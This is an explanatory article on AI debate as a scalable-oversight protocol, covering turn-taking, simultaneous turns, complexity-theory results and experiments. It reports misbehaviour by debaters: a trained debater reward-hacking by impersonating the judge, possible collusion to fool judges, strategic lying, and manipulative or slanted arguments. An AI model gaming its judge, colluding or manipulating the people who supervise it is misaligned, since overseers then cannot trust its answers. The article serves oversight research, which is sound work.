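# Turn-taking in AI debate: why debaters alternate, and the alternatives to it

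## What a debate protocol is and what the speaking order decides

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. Developers can use the verdict as a reward for training the debaters or as a check on an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their debaters alternate turns in a single thread, and each reads everything said before its turn. Other researchers have since changed who speaks when, and some have dropped the competition between debaters.

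Debate is meant to address a weakness in how companies train AI models. Much of that training relies on people rating a model's outputs, which works only as long as the raters can tell good from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can show a model how to classify an image, and they can see whether a robot did a backflip even if they could never steer it through one. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so another system has to point it out. That objection may also be wrong in a way the person misses, and so may the reply to it. In a debate, the objections and replies continue until they reach a statement that the person can judge.

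Scalable oversight is the general problem of how to keep supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that people may be unable to judge even a superhuman system's justification for its behaviour.

### The basic game

The simplest version of the 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
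2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge also needs a rule for picking the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest that the winner "is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

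Once the model is trained, a user can stop after step 2, with the stated answer, because the debates have already shaped the model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. One debater, Alice, writes a solution. The other, Bob, criticises it without having to offer a rival answer, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only Alice's first response at deployment. They accept that Bob may lie, since they care only about how the pressure of the debate affects that response.

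In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither debater benefits from helping its opponent. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge model votes eight times on each debate, and the votes set the training reward. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. This is strictly a constant-sum game, because the rewards add up to one rather than zero, but the equilibria are the same. The incentive not to cooperate holds only if the debaters are trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that systems that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

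Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The hope rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is so, a lying debater facing a competent opponent would do better to switch to the truth, so lying cannot be part of an equilibrium. But if judges find lies more convincing than refutations, training on the game produces skilled liars. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be settled for each setting.

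An equilibrium is of little use unless training can reach it. The proposed method is self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way. Irving and colleagues warned that debaters might become honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest opponent they met in training. Kenton and colleagues looked for this kind of cycle in 2026 by matching each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. They saw no clear cycling, though comparing debaters from such nearby points could miss a slow cycle.

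### Consultancy, hidden texts and the QuALITY task

Experimenters usually test whether debate helps the judge by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. They meant this to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, where the raters cannot tell right from wrong. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the researchers considered consultancy an easy baseline to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

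Experiments also need debaters who know more than the judge. The standard way to create this information asymmetry is to show the debaters a text or an image that the judge cannot see. The best-known example uses QuALITY, a collection of long texts with multiple-choice questions. The debaters read a story and argue for two different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only the parts of the story that the debaters quote, and a tool checks that each quotation appears in the text.

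On tasks of this kind, the 2024 study found that judges did better after a debate than when they answered with neither a debate nor the text, but no better than judges who had the text. On mathematics, logic and other tasks with nothing hidden, debate had a small advantage or none over answering directly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise objects that most of the field's positive findings depend on keeping reference material from the judge. This matters because a superhuman system's advantage over people is unlikely to come mainly from having read a document they haven't.

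In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hiding any text from the judges. They asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life or supersonic aircraft. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Consultancy brought no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. The study supports putting two opponents before a human judge, but it doesn't test whether they should alternate, because its debaters wrote simultaneously.

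### Four choices inside turn-taking

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses "debate protocol" to mean a set of rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. A linear turn-taking rule determines four things: what each debater has seen before speaking, who chooses the next point, whether the judge speaks, and how much of the exchange the judge reads. Each alternative to turn-taking changes one or more of these.

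The speaking order decides what each debater has seen before making a statement. When debaters alternate, the later speaker can tailor a statement to what the opponent has just said. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this gave Bob a clear advantage in the DeepMind experiment, since Alice had to write a solution that would withstand any criticism Bob then chose. In early runs, Bob won almost every debate until the researchers capped the length of the critiques. The judge also favoured long-winded critics, so those runs do not isolate the effect of speaking second. In simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round without seeing the other's statement for that round, though they do read the earlier rounds. Carro and colleagues chose this format because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker.

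An argument can go in many directions, but a single thread follows only one, and under turn-taking the debater whose turn it is chooses which. In training, Bob learned both to attack steps that Alice had skipped and to quibble over the wording of the problem. A protocol can instead let the judge choose the direction, for example, or use a rule that splits a claim into parts and selects one to debate. It can also let a debater reopen an old point by questioning a copy of the opponent restored to an earlier stage of the debate.

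In the basic debate game, the judge is silent until the verdict, while in consultancy the judge asks questions throughout. Many comparisons between the two therefore change both the number of AI systems arguing and the judge's role, which makes it harder to tell what causes a difference in accuracy.

**How much the judge reads.** In the basic game, the judge reads the whole transcript, and this is still a standard way to model debate formally. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the debaters produce alternating arguments c₁, c₂, …, c₂ₙ, and a judge v decides whether the transcript proves that the answer to question x is y. In other protocols, the judge checks only a small part of a much longer argument. This restriction differs from information asymmetry, as in the QuALITY debates, where the judge cannot see the story but reads everything the debaters say about it.

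The number of turns is separate from their order, although each added turn gives the judge more to read. Kenton and colleagues (2026) compared three lengths: Alice's solution alone, the solution with Bob's critique, and both of these with a rebuttal from Alice. The rebuttal did not help their standard judge. When they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and keeping its written verdict under fifty words, each added turn made the verdicts more reliable over the course of training, and the rebuttal nearly made up for the weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) saw no measurable change when they removed the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles. A single critique provided most of the benefit. They used debate only to label answers and trained no debaters, so their finding does not show how rebuttals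 might affect a model in training.

### Present use

The word "debate" also refers to a different technique, in which several AI models discuss a question in rounds, read each other's answers, and settle the result by majority vote. The aim is a better answer from the group. No weaker judge has to follow the argument, and no model is rewarded for exposing an opponent's mistake, so the results provide little evidence about whether a judge can supervise a stronger system. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that on reasoning tasks the technique did no better than a simple majority vote over the same number of responses. Carro and colleagues also combined votes, but the voters were panels of people who had read a debate, so their study is still an example of judged debate.

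Judged debate remains a research method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reviews safety measures and reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Developers do not publish everything about how they train their models, so undocumented use is possible.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), however, did train debaters, using assigned answers on QuALITY. The 2026 DeepMind experiment came closer to the way companies train their models. It was designed around reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task. Without an opponent, Alice's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Alice had learned, among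 other tricks, to insert text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob as an opponent, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and training without an opponent.

The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Achieving it took extra training steps and depended on the cap on Bob's critiques, which may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. The researchers have not yet shown the same effect on tasks with no checkable answer, where they most want to use debate.

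Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal and now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the developers' plans all include some version of scalable oversight, alongside training a model's character and monitoring its behaviour. Irving also believes, but does not know for certain, that developers already train models against the models' own critiques. This training keeps the critic but needs no exchange between opponents. Irving said long exchanges were not yet possible because models lost accuracy after a couple of adversarial turns and the argument broke down, whereas people can argue for hours.

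## The 2018 proposal: why the debaters alternate along a single line of argument

Irving and colleagues wanted a person to be able to judge a debate after a few statements, even when the full case for an answer is too large for anyone to read. They picture the full case as a tree. The question is the root, each branch is a statement a debater could make, and the branches from it are the possible replies. Whether an answer is correct may depend on the whole tree, but a debate follows only one path through it. They argue that when two strong opponents choose the path, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

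### Why a debate can be short

The 2018 proposal's main example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska. A person who hears only this cannot tell whether there is a better destination. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the person leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

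A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska, unaware of the expedited service. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until a debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

The debate leaves out most of the relevant facts, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. If Alice tried to switch to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that penalizing a switch would be unnatural between two people learning from each other. But they are interested in the end of training, when each debater should already be using its best argument, so a debater that changes its answer concedes that its first answer was not the best one.

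Some arguments seem inherently long, such as a proof with a thousand steps. A debater can shorten the dispute by stating what holds at the halfway point, and the opponent then chooses which half to contest. After ten such choices, only one step is left to check.

This is why a debate can follow a single line of argument. The debaters take turns because each reply is meant to pick out the weak point in the previous statement. For example, Bob can't mention the expedited service until Alice has raised the passport.

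### The analogy with Go

The board game Go has the same structure. If AlphaZero proposes a move, a beginner cannot tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the beginner only has to count the score. Whether the first move was right depends on every game that could have followed, but a single game between strong players is still evidence. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur who watches two professionals play one game. The amateur could not have evaluated the moves, but the winner is probably the better player.

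The analogy to Go supports training debaters through self-play more strongly than it supports relying on a human judge. AlphaZero showed that self-play can find very strong moves in a game with an exact scoring rule. In a debate, a person's judgment replaces that rule, and Go provides no evidence about how well people score arguments.

Taking turns also suits the way AlphaZero trained. When players alternate and can see every earlier move, a program can search ahead through sequences of moves and replies. If both players move at once, neither sees the other's move first, and the best strategy may be to choose at random among several moves. Irving and colleagues thought such a game might be noisier or harder to learn, but they listed simultaneous statements as one remedy if speaking first or second turned out to be an advantage.

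Debaters who take turns are like Go players, who can both see the whole board but not each other's thoughts. "AI safety via debate" (2018) also proposes giving each debater access to the other's internal activations from earlier turns. Intentional lies would then be trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute in front of the judge.

Irving and colleagues' case for taking turns rests on theory and on the success of self-play in other games, because they did not test alternation against any other speaking order. In their one formal experiment, debaters always took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier.

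### What each turn adds

The theory comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They give the debaters unlimited computing power and ask how hard a problem H can settle with the debaters' help.

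Without debaters, H has to answer the question q by itself. The problems it can solve this way form the class P. If Alice may offer one statement for H to check, the class grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. For example, filling in a very large Sudoku grid may take an extremely long time, but checking a completed grid is quick.

When Bob can reply, Alice wins if she has a statement x such that H still decides in her favour for every reply y. In logical notation, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Letting Alice answer Bob adds another ∃ to the formula, and letting Bob answer her adds another ∀. Each turn takes the debate one level up the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that begins with P and NP.

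| Statements in the debate | When Alice can win | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, the second level |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | ΣₙP, the nth level |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | The same pattern, continued | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the solution takes. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps if the description of each state stays reasonably small.

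The levels come from alternation. If Alice makes two statements in a row, they amount to one longer statement, so the second adds no level. The order matters too. It is true that for every whole number there is a larger one, but false that there is a whole number larger than all the others. In the true sentence, the larger number can depend on the first number. Similarly, a debater's reply can depend on the statement it answers if the debater has seen that statement.

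The mathematics goes back to *Alternation* (1981), in which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described a theoretical computer called an alternating Turing machine. It extended an existing kind of machine, which accepts an input if at least one of its possible computations succeeds, by adding steps at which every possible continuation must succeed. Chandra and colleagues proved that, in polynomial time, alternating machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that limiting them to k alternating blocks of steps restricts them to problems at level k of the polynomial hierarchy. In a debate, Alice makes the choices where one success is enough, and Bob makes the choices where every continuation must succeed.

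One of their proofs also uses repeated halving. To confirm that a long computation leads from one state to another, a machine guesses the state at the midpoint and then checks each half in the same way. Because the length halves each time, even an exponentially long computation needs only polynomially many rounds of halving.

Irving and colleagues use this equivalence to prove their theorem that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the correct answer. Their two-sentence proof is that any problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating formula, and a debate plays out that formula as a game.

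The theorem gives only limited support to debate with human judges, because it guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem, while developers have to use the judges they have. Irving and colleagues think that above some threshold of judging ability, debate would be limited in practice only by the debaters' skill, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold. They call the complexity argument an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

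No one has proved that the lower levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ, either. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). If the two classes were equal, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, and a fixed number of extra turns would add no power. The benefit of each extra turn therefore rests on a conjecture, though most researchers expect the classes to differ.

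### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the primes below some very large limit. A small case shows how the debate works. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

The judge does not count the primes. Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two numbers must be wrong too, because two correct numbers would add up to the correct total. Bob picks a half with a wrong number, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

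| Range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0 to 7, 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8 to 11, 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 to 13, 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

After four choices, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks it, finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put her mistake elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes below 8 and two above, but Bob would then have chosen the lower half. If Alice had said there were six primes and divided every range truthfully, Bob would have had no winning choice.

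Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes below a million takes twenty rounds. The judge only adds small numbers and tests one number at the end. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later proved, for a different protocol, that a judge needs to inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size (*Debate is efficient with your time*, 2026).

The example also shows why Bob has to speak after Alice. If he chose a half before hearing how she divided the total, she could put the whole error in the other half and defend a true number from then on.

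### Debate compared with a tree of subquestions

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, another proposal for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer directly. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions. The AI system answers them, breaking them down further where necessary, and the person combines the results into an answer to the original question. The system then learns to give that answer directly. Because human time is expensive, other models learn to imitate how the person asks subquestions and combines answers.

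Debate and amplification both work on a tree, and both have the power of PSPACE in theory, because a polynomially long game between opponents and a polynomially deep series of subquestions define the same class. Amplification visits more of the tree, since it builds an answer from all the subquestions the person asks, while a debate follows only the branch the debaters dispute.

This can make a debate much shallower than amplification. Suppose there are 1,024 possible vacation destinations and a person can only compare two at a time. Amplification needs something like a ten-round knockout tournament. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the person compares the two, so Alice can win only if she starts with the best destination.

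The debate is shorter because Bob searches for the weak points. In the basic version of amplification, the subquestions imitate those that people ask, so the method can fail if people cannot think of a subquestion that would expose a mistake. Bob learns to find weak points because he wins by doing so. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the questioner as an opponent of the answerer. That would make the two methods similar, although a judge scores a debate as a whole, while amplification provides feedback on every step.

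### How well the debaters have to play

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. If he guesses, he has to be right four times in a row to find the false claim about 15, which is a one in sixteen chance. Once he picks a half that Alice has counted correctly, she has only true claims left to defend.

Small chances of error add up over a longer debate when the verdict depends on a single path. Suppose that Bob picks the correct half 95% of the time, with each choice independent of the others, and that Alice always confines her error to one half. Over the twenty rounds needed for a range of about a million, he would expose her only about 36% of the time. This calculation assumes a strict protocol, and Bob might be able to return to an earlier point in a freer debate. If Bob knows that the total is wrong but cannot feasibly work out where, Alice has what later researchers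 called an obfuscated argument.

The 2018 paper does not prove that nearly optimal debaters are nearly honest. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but would not set out to mislead, and they concede that this hope is "far from a solid argument." In OpenAI's announcement of the method, they also acknowledged that they had no theoretical guarantee that self-play would reach optimal play. The debaters must also be about equally strong, because if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she could tell lies that he could not refute. Training both debaters as copies of one model meets this requirement.

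The 2018 proposal includes a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A researcher can ask the judge for an opinion after every statement. If the opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate has not settled anything.

A question may also be too hard to settle within the limit on statements. In that case, Irving and colleagues want the winning strategy to be admitting ignorance, but the debater has to defend the admission. Suppose Alice says a game of Go cannot be decided within a hundred moves. Bob then plays to win quickly and Alice plays to delay. If Bob wins within the hundred moves, Alice was wrong; otherwise, she has made her point. The judge has to avoid accepting such admissions too readily, because debate would be useless if debaters could win every time by arguing that nobody can know.

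### A judge who accepts that one refutation is enough

In the prime-counting debate, one false number defeats Alice, because a total cannot be right if the parts are wrong. Irving and colleagues want the same rule in ordinary debates. A debater should win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the rest go unanswered. They contrast this with competitive debating between people, where a side loses credit for every argument it fails to address. Without the rule, each debater would have to answer every argument, and the debate would again have to cover the whole tree.

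People may find the rule hard to accept. Irving and colleagues describe a judge who hears two points from Bob, one of them emotionally powerful. Alice shows that the weaker point was misleading, but the judge is still tempted to believe the powerful one. They suggest instructing judges explicitly to follow the rule. The rule also gives debaters a reason to make only claims they can defend, since each extra claim gives the opponent something else to attack.

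A harder problem arises if both debaters accept something the judge does not. Neither will use a turn to argue for it, so the judge's mistake may go uncorrected. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. They suggested training judges, taking a majority vote among several, and giving more weight to those who judge well.

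The way debaters write can also influence a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people six-turn debates about detective stories. Two AI debaters took turns, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in a manipulative style, for instance by adding jargon, unnecessary length or logical fallacies. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

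That result counts against the assumption that people judge a debate only on its merits. But Liu and colleagues left the other side's statements unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy, as taking turns is supposed to allow. The result therefore does not show how well an opponent could undo the damage. The researchers also kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so a typical attempt might have less effect.

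### Evidence that does not fit on one line

Many conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence that are convincing only together. A doctor may diagnose an illness from five symptoms, none of which is decisive. If the opponent can win the debate by showing that one symptom is common in healthy people, a sound diagnosis will lose.

Irving and colleagues have two replies. Debaters can state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A debater can also summarise how all the evidence combines and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as in the prime-counting example. They do not know whether it works in general, and suspect that a judge would need to understand probabilistic reasoning. No sequence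 of replies, alternating or not, can help a judge who does not know how to weigh the pieces together.

Statistics are hard to debate even when the arithmetic is simple. To dispute the average of a large data set, the debaters have to keep dividing the data into smaller groups until they reach a single entry. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the size of the data set, and the judge has to understand how the debaters define each group.

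Halving can fail altogether when chance is involved. Suppose Alice simulates a process with a random element at each step, such as the movement of a price. She can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob cannot point to a false step, because there isn't one. He could sometimes show that the fluctuations don't cancel out as they should, or present a second plausible simulation that ends differently. But a dishonest Bob could also use a second simulation to discredit a reasonable first one. Irving and colleagues left the problem open.

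"AI safety via debate" also considers how much a judge can follow. In a debate of a hundred statements, a person might understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this is enough to judge the debate. An amateur can check a game of Go by confirming that each move obeys the rules and then looking at the final score, and the PSPACE result still holds as long as each statement has polynomial size. But people who see only fragments of an argument may make more mistakes than the theory allows for.

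A similar worry is that the judge may not know the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice has to name the first mistake, so she cannot keep retreating to earlier lines. The argument eventually narrows to one inference, which the judge may be able to check by its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they treat it as a question to test with people.

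### Finding the winning strategy

The PSPACE theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but the debaters still have to learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* treats learning the strategy as a separate problem. The debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides. In each round they receive a question, the Proposer answers it, and the Responder argues against that answer. They see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The paper measures success by how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

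In one example, the Proposer answers a single yes-or-no question and chooses between two arguments, one sound and one unsound. The judge gives the correct answer after the sound argument whatever the Responder says, but after the unsound one it adopts whichever answer the Responder's reply supports. If the Responder always objects, the Proposer loses with every combination of answer and argument except the correct answer with the sound argument. The Proposer tries the combinations in random order and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

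If the Responder always goes along with the Proposer instead, the Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with both the wrong answer and the unsound argument. It then wins every round and has no reason to change.

The way researchers score a Responder might lead it to go along with an argument instead of objecting. Earlier theoretical work on debate counted a debater's losses. In the worst case, the Responder always faces the sound argument and loses every round, so going along scores no worse than objecting. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proposes counting only the losses the Responder could have avoided, a measure known as regret. Under this measure, objecting is the better strategy. Ordinary training may not need this correction, because a Responder that faces some weak arguments will win more often if it objects.

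Minimising regret does not always make competition effective. In another example, opponents who each minimise their worst-case regret can get the answer wrong in half the rounds, whereas debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake. The researchers constructed these cases to show what is possible, so they provide little evidence of how often competition hinders learning in practice.

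The same paper has a more general objection to the PSPACE argument. A superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems, because any computer faces much the same limits on computation. Its advantage over people is more likely to come from learning facts about the world that they have not learned. If so, the theorem describes an advantage that such systems may never have, and learning deserves more attention than computing power.

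The judge's mistakes can also harm learning disproportionately. Suppose the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then in some cases any learner will make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. By contrast, in ordinary learning from labelled examples, a good method's error rate eventually settles near the rate of wrong labels. The proof covers cooperating debaters, so it does not show whether competing ones would do better or worse with the same judge.

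### Correct verdicts that still steer the judge

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways that nobody intended. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater may correctly argue that the bridge is unsafe, using only accurate evidence. But if the debater chooses evidence that hints at poor maintenance, the judge may also come to blame the people responsible for the bridge, although the debate was not about them.

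The debater can do this because there is usually more than one way to win. Holland and colleagues proved their result for a protocol based on a long written computation. In that protocol, a debater can slant many of its reports slightly with little risk of losing, and the information conveyed by the slant builds up over the rounds. Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge a slant that persists across several reports. This makes the slant harder to hide but gives the judge more to check.

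They did not study free debate in alternating turns. The concern plausibly applies there too, since a judge who sees one path through the tree depends on the debaters for everything on it. Irving and colleagues had suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater exposes it, even if the original question goes unanswered. This gives the opponent a reason to speak up about the maintenance hints. In self-play, however, the opponent is a copy of the same model and may have the same blind spots.

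## Both debaters speaking at the same time

When debaters alternate, the later speaker can respond to the opponent's latest statement, and the last statement goes unanswered. If the liar speaks last, the speaking order helps the wrong side. Irving and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 with debaters who revealed pixels instead of writing arguments.

### A debate about a handwritten digit

The experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters see an image of a digit, but the judge does not. The honest debater argues for the correct digit, and the liar argues for a different one. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has seen four or six. They can reveal only pixels that are part of the pen stroke and cannot misreport them, so the liar can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show.

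The judge is an image classifier trained in advance to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen stroke pixels. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. The researchers then left the judge unchanged. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers, which debate is supposed to do without.

Each debater chose its pixels without any training, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that have led to wins. Before every move, the program ran 10,000 trials and checked the judge's decision at the end of each. This gave the debaters exact predictions of the judge's reactions, which they would not have with a human judge.

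The game had two versions. With precommitment, the liar names a false digit before anyone reveals a pixel, and the judge decides which of the two named digits fits better. Without precommitment, the liar doesn't have to name a digit and wins if the judge chooses any wrong one.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Honest debater wins, no precommitment | Honest debater wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
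| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

The honest debater always did better moving second. Without precommitment, the advantage was 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With precommitment, it was about three points with either number of pixels.

Precommitment matters because a liar who has not named a digit can wait to see how the game develops. If the liar also moves last, it can look at all the other pixels and add the one that pushes the judge towards whichever wrong digit the judge is closest to accepting. Once the liar has named a digit, the honest debater has to rule out only that one, instead of all nine wrong digits, with a handful of pixels. The researchers still let the liar benefit from choosing its best lie, by playing a separate game for each wrong digit and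 counting the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded.

The lies that still worked mostly passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only stroke pixels. The rule prevented an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Changing the speaking order would not make that evidence available.

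### Stealing the first player's strategy

Irving and colleagues also give a general reason why moving second helps in this game. Suppose the honest debater has a plan that wins from the first move, whatever the liar does. The honest debater can then use the same plan when moving second:

1. The liar reveals a pixel. The honest debater ignores it for now and plays the plan's opening move.
2. The liar reveals another pixel. The honest debater ignores this one and plays the plan's answer to the liar's first pixel.
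3. The debaters continue in this way, with the honest debater always one pixel behind, until the liar's last pixel takes the place of the final reply in the plan.

The judge ends up with a set of pixels that the plan could have produced from the first move, so the honest debater wins. The liar can steal a winning plan in the same way. Moving second is therefore at least as good as moving first for either debater. The argument has a small gap, because the liar may already have revealed the pixel the plan calls for next, forcing the honest debater to reveal a different one.

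The proof depends on a judge who looks only at the final set of pixels. In a written debate, the order of the statements changes their meaning, and a debater cannot sensibly ignore the latest one. Speaking first might help, for example by letting a debater frame the question. Irving and colleagues expected that a real debate could favor either the first or the second speaker, and that researchers could measure the advantage.

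### Three remedies and what they cost

Irving and colleagues suggest three ways to correct an advantage from the speaking order.

If both debaters write at the same time, neither gains an advantage from going first or second, but the game may be harder to learn in training. Later researchers used simultaneous turns, both in OpenAI's 2020 rules for debates between people and in Khan and colleagues (2024).

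The debaters can also debate twice, swapping who speaks first, and the judge then decides who did better overall. They can still reply to each other, but the judge has twice as much to read.

A judge could give the disadvantaged speaker a points handicap, just as the player who moves second in Go receives 6.5 extra points, known as komi. This requires a verdict in the form of a score, not just a win or a loss. Irving and colleagues did not know how to ask a person for such a score, but they noted that win-or-lose verdicts could work if they were noisy enough relative to the advantage, because a debater's share of wins would then act as a score. Repeated votes, as in the 2026 DeepMind experiment, can also produce a graded score. The handicap would need regular adjustment, because the value of speaking second may change as the debaters improve.

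Graded scores might also discourage gambling. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A debater who is losing might similarly try a risky lie. Irving and colleagues suggest giving one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score, so that a gamble that usually makes things worse would lower the debater's score on average.

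Simultaneous statements also delay replies. Irving and colleagues informally tried a game in which people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. In their example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If both write at once, Alice can't answer Bob's lie until the next round, and if he saves it for the last round, she can't answer it at all. Both debaters can do this in a simultaneous debate, whereas only the final speaker can under alternation.

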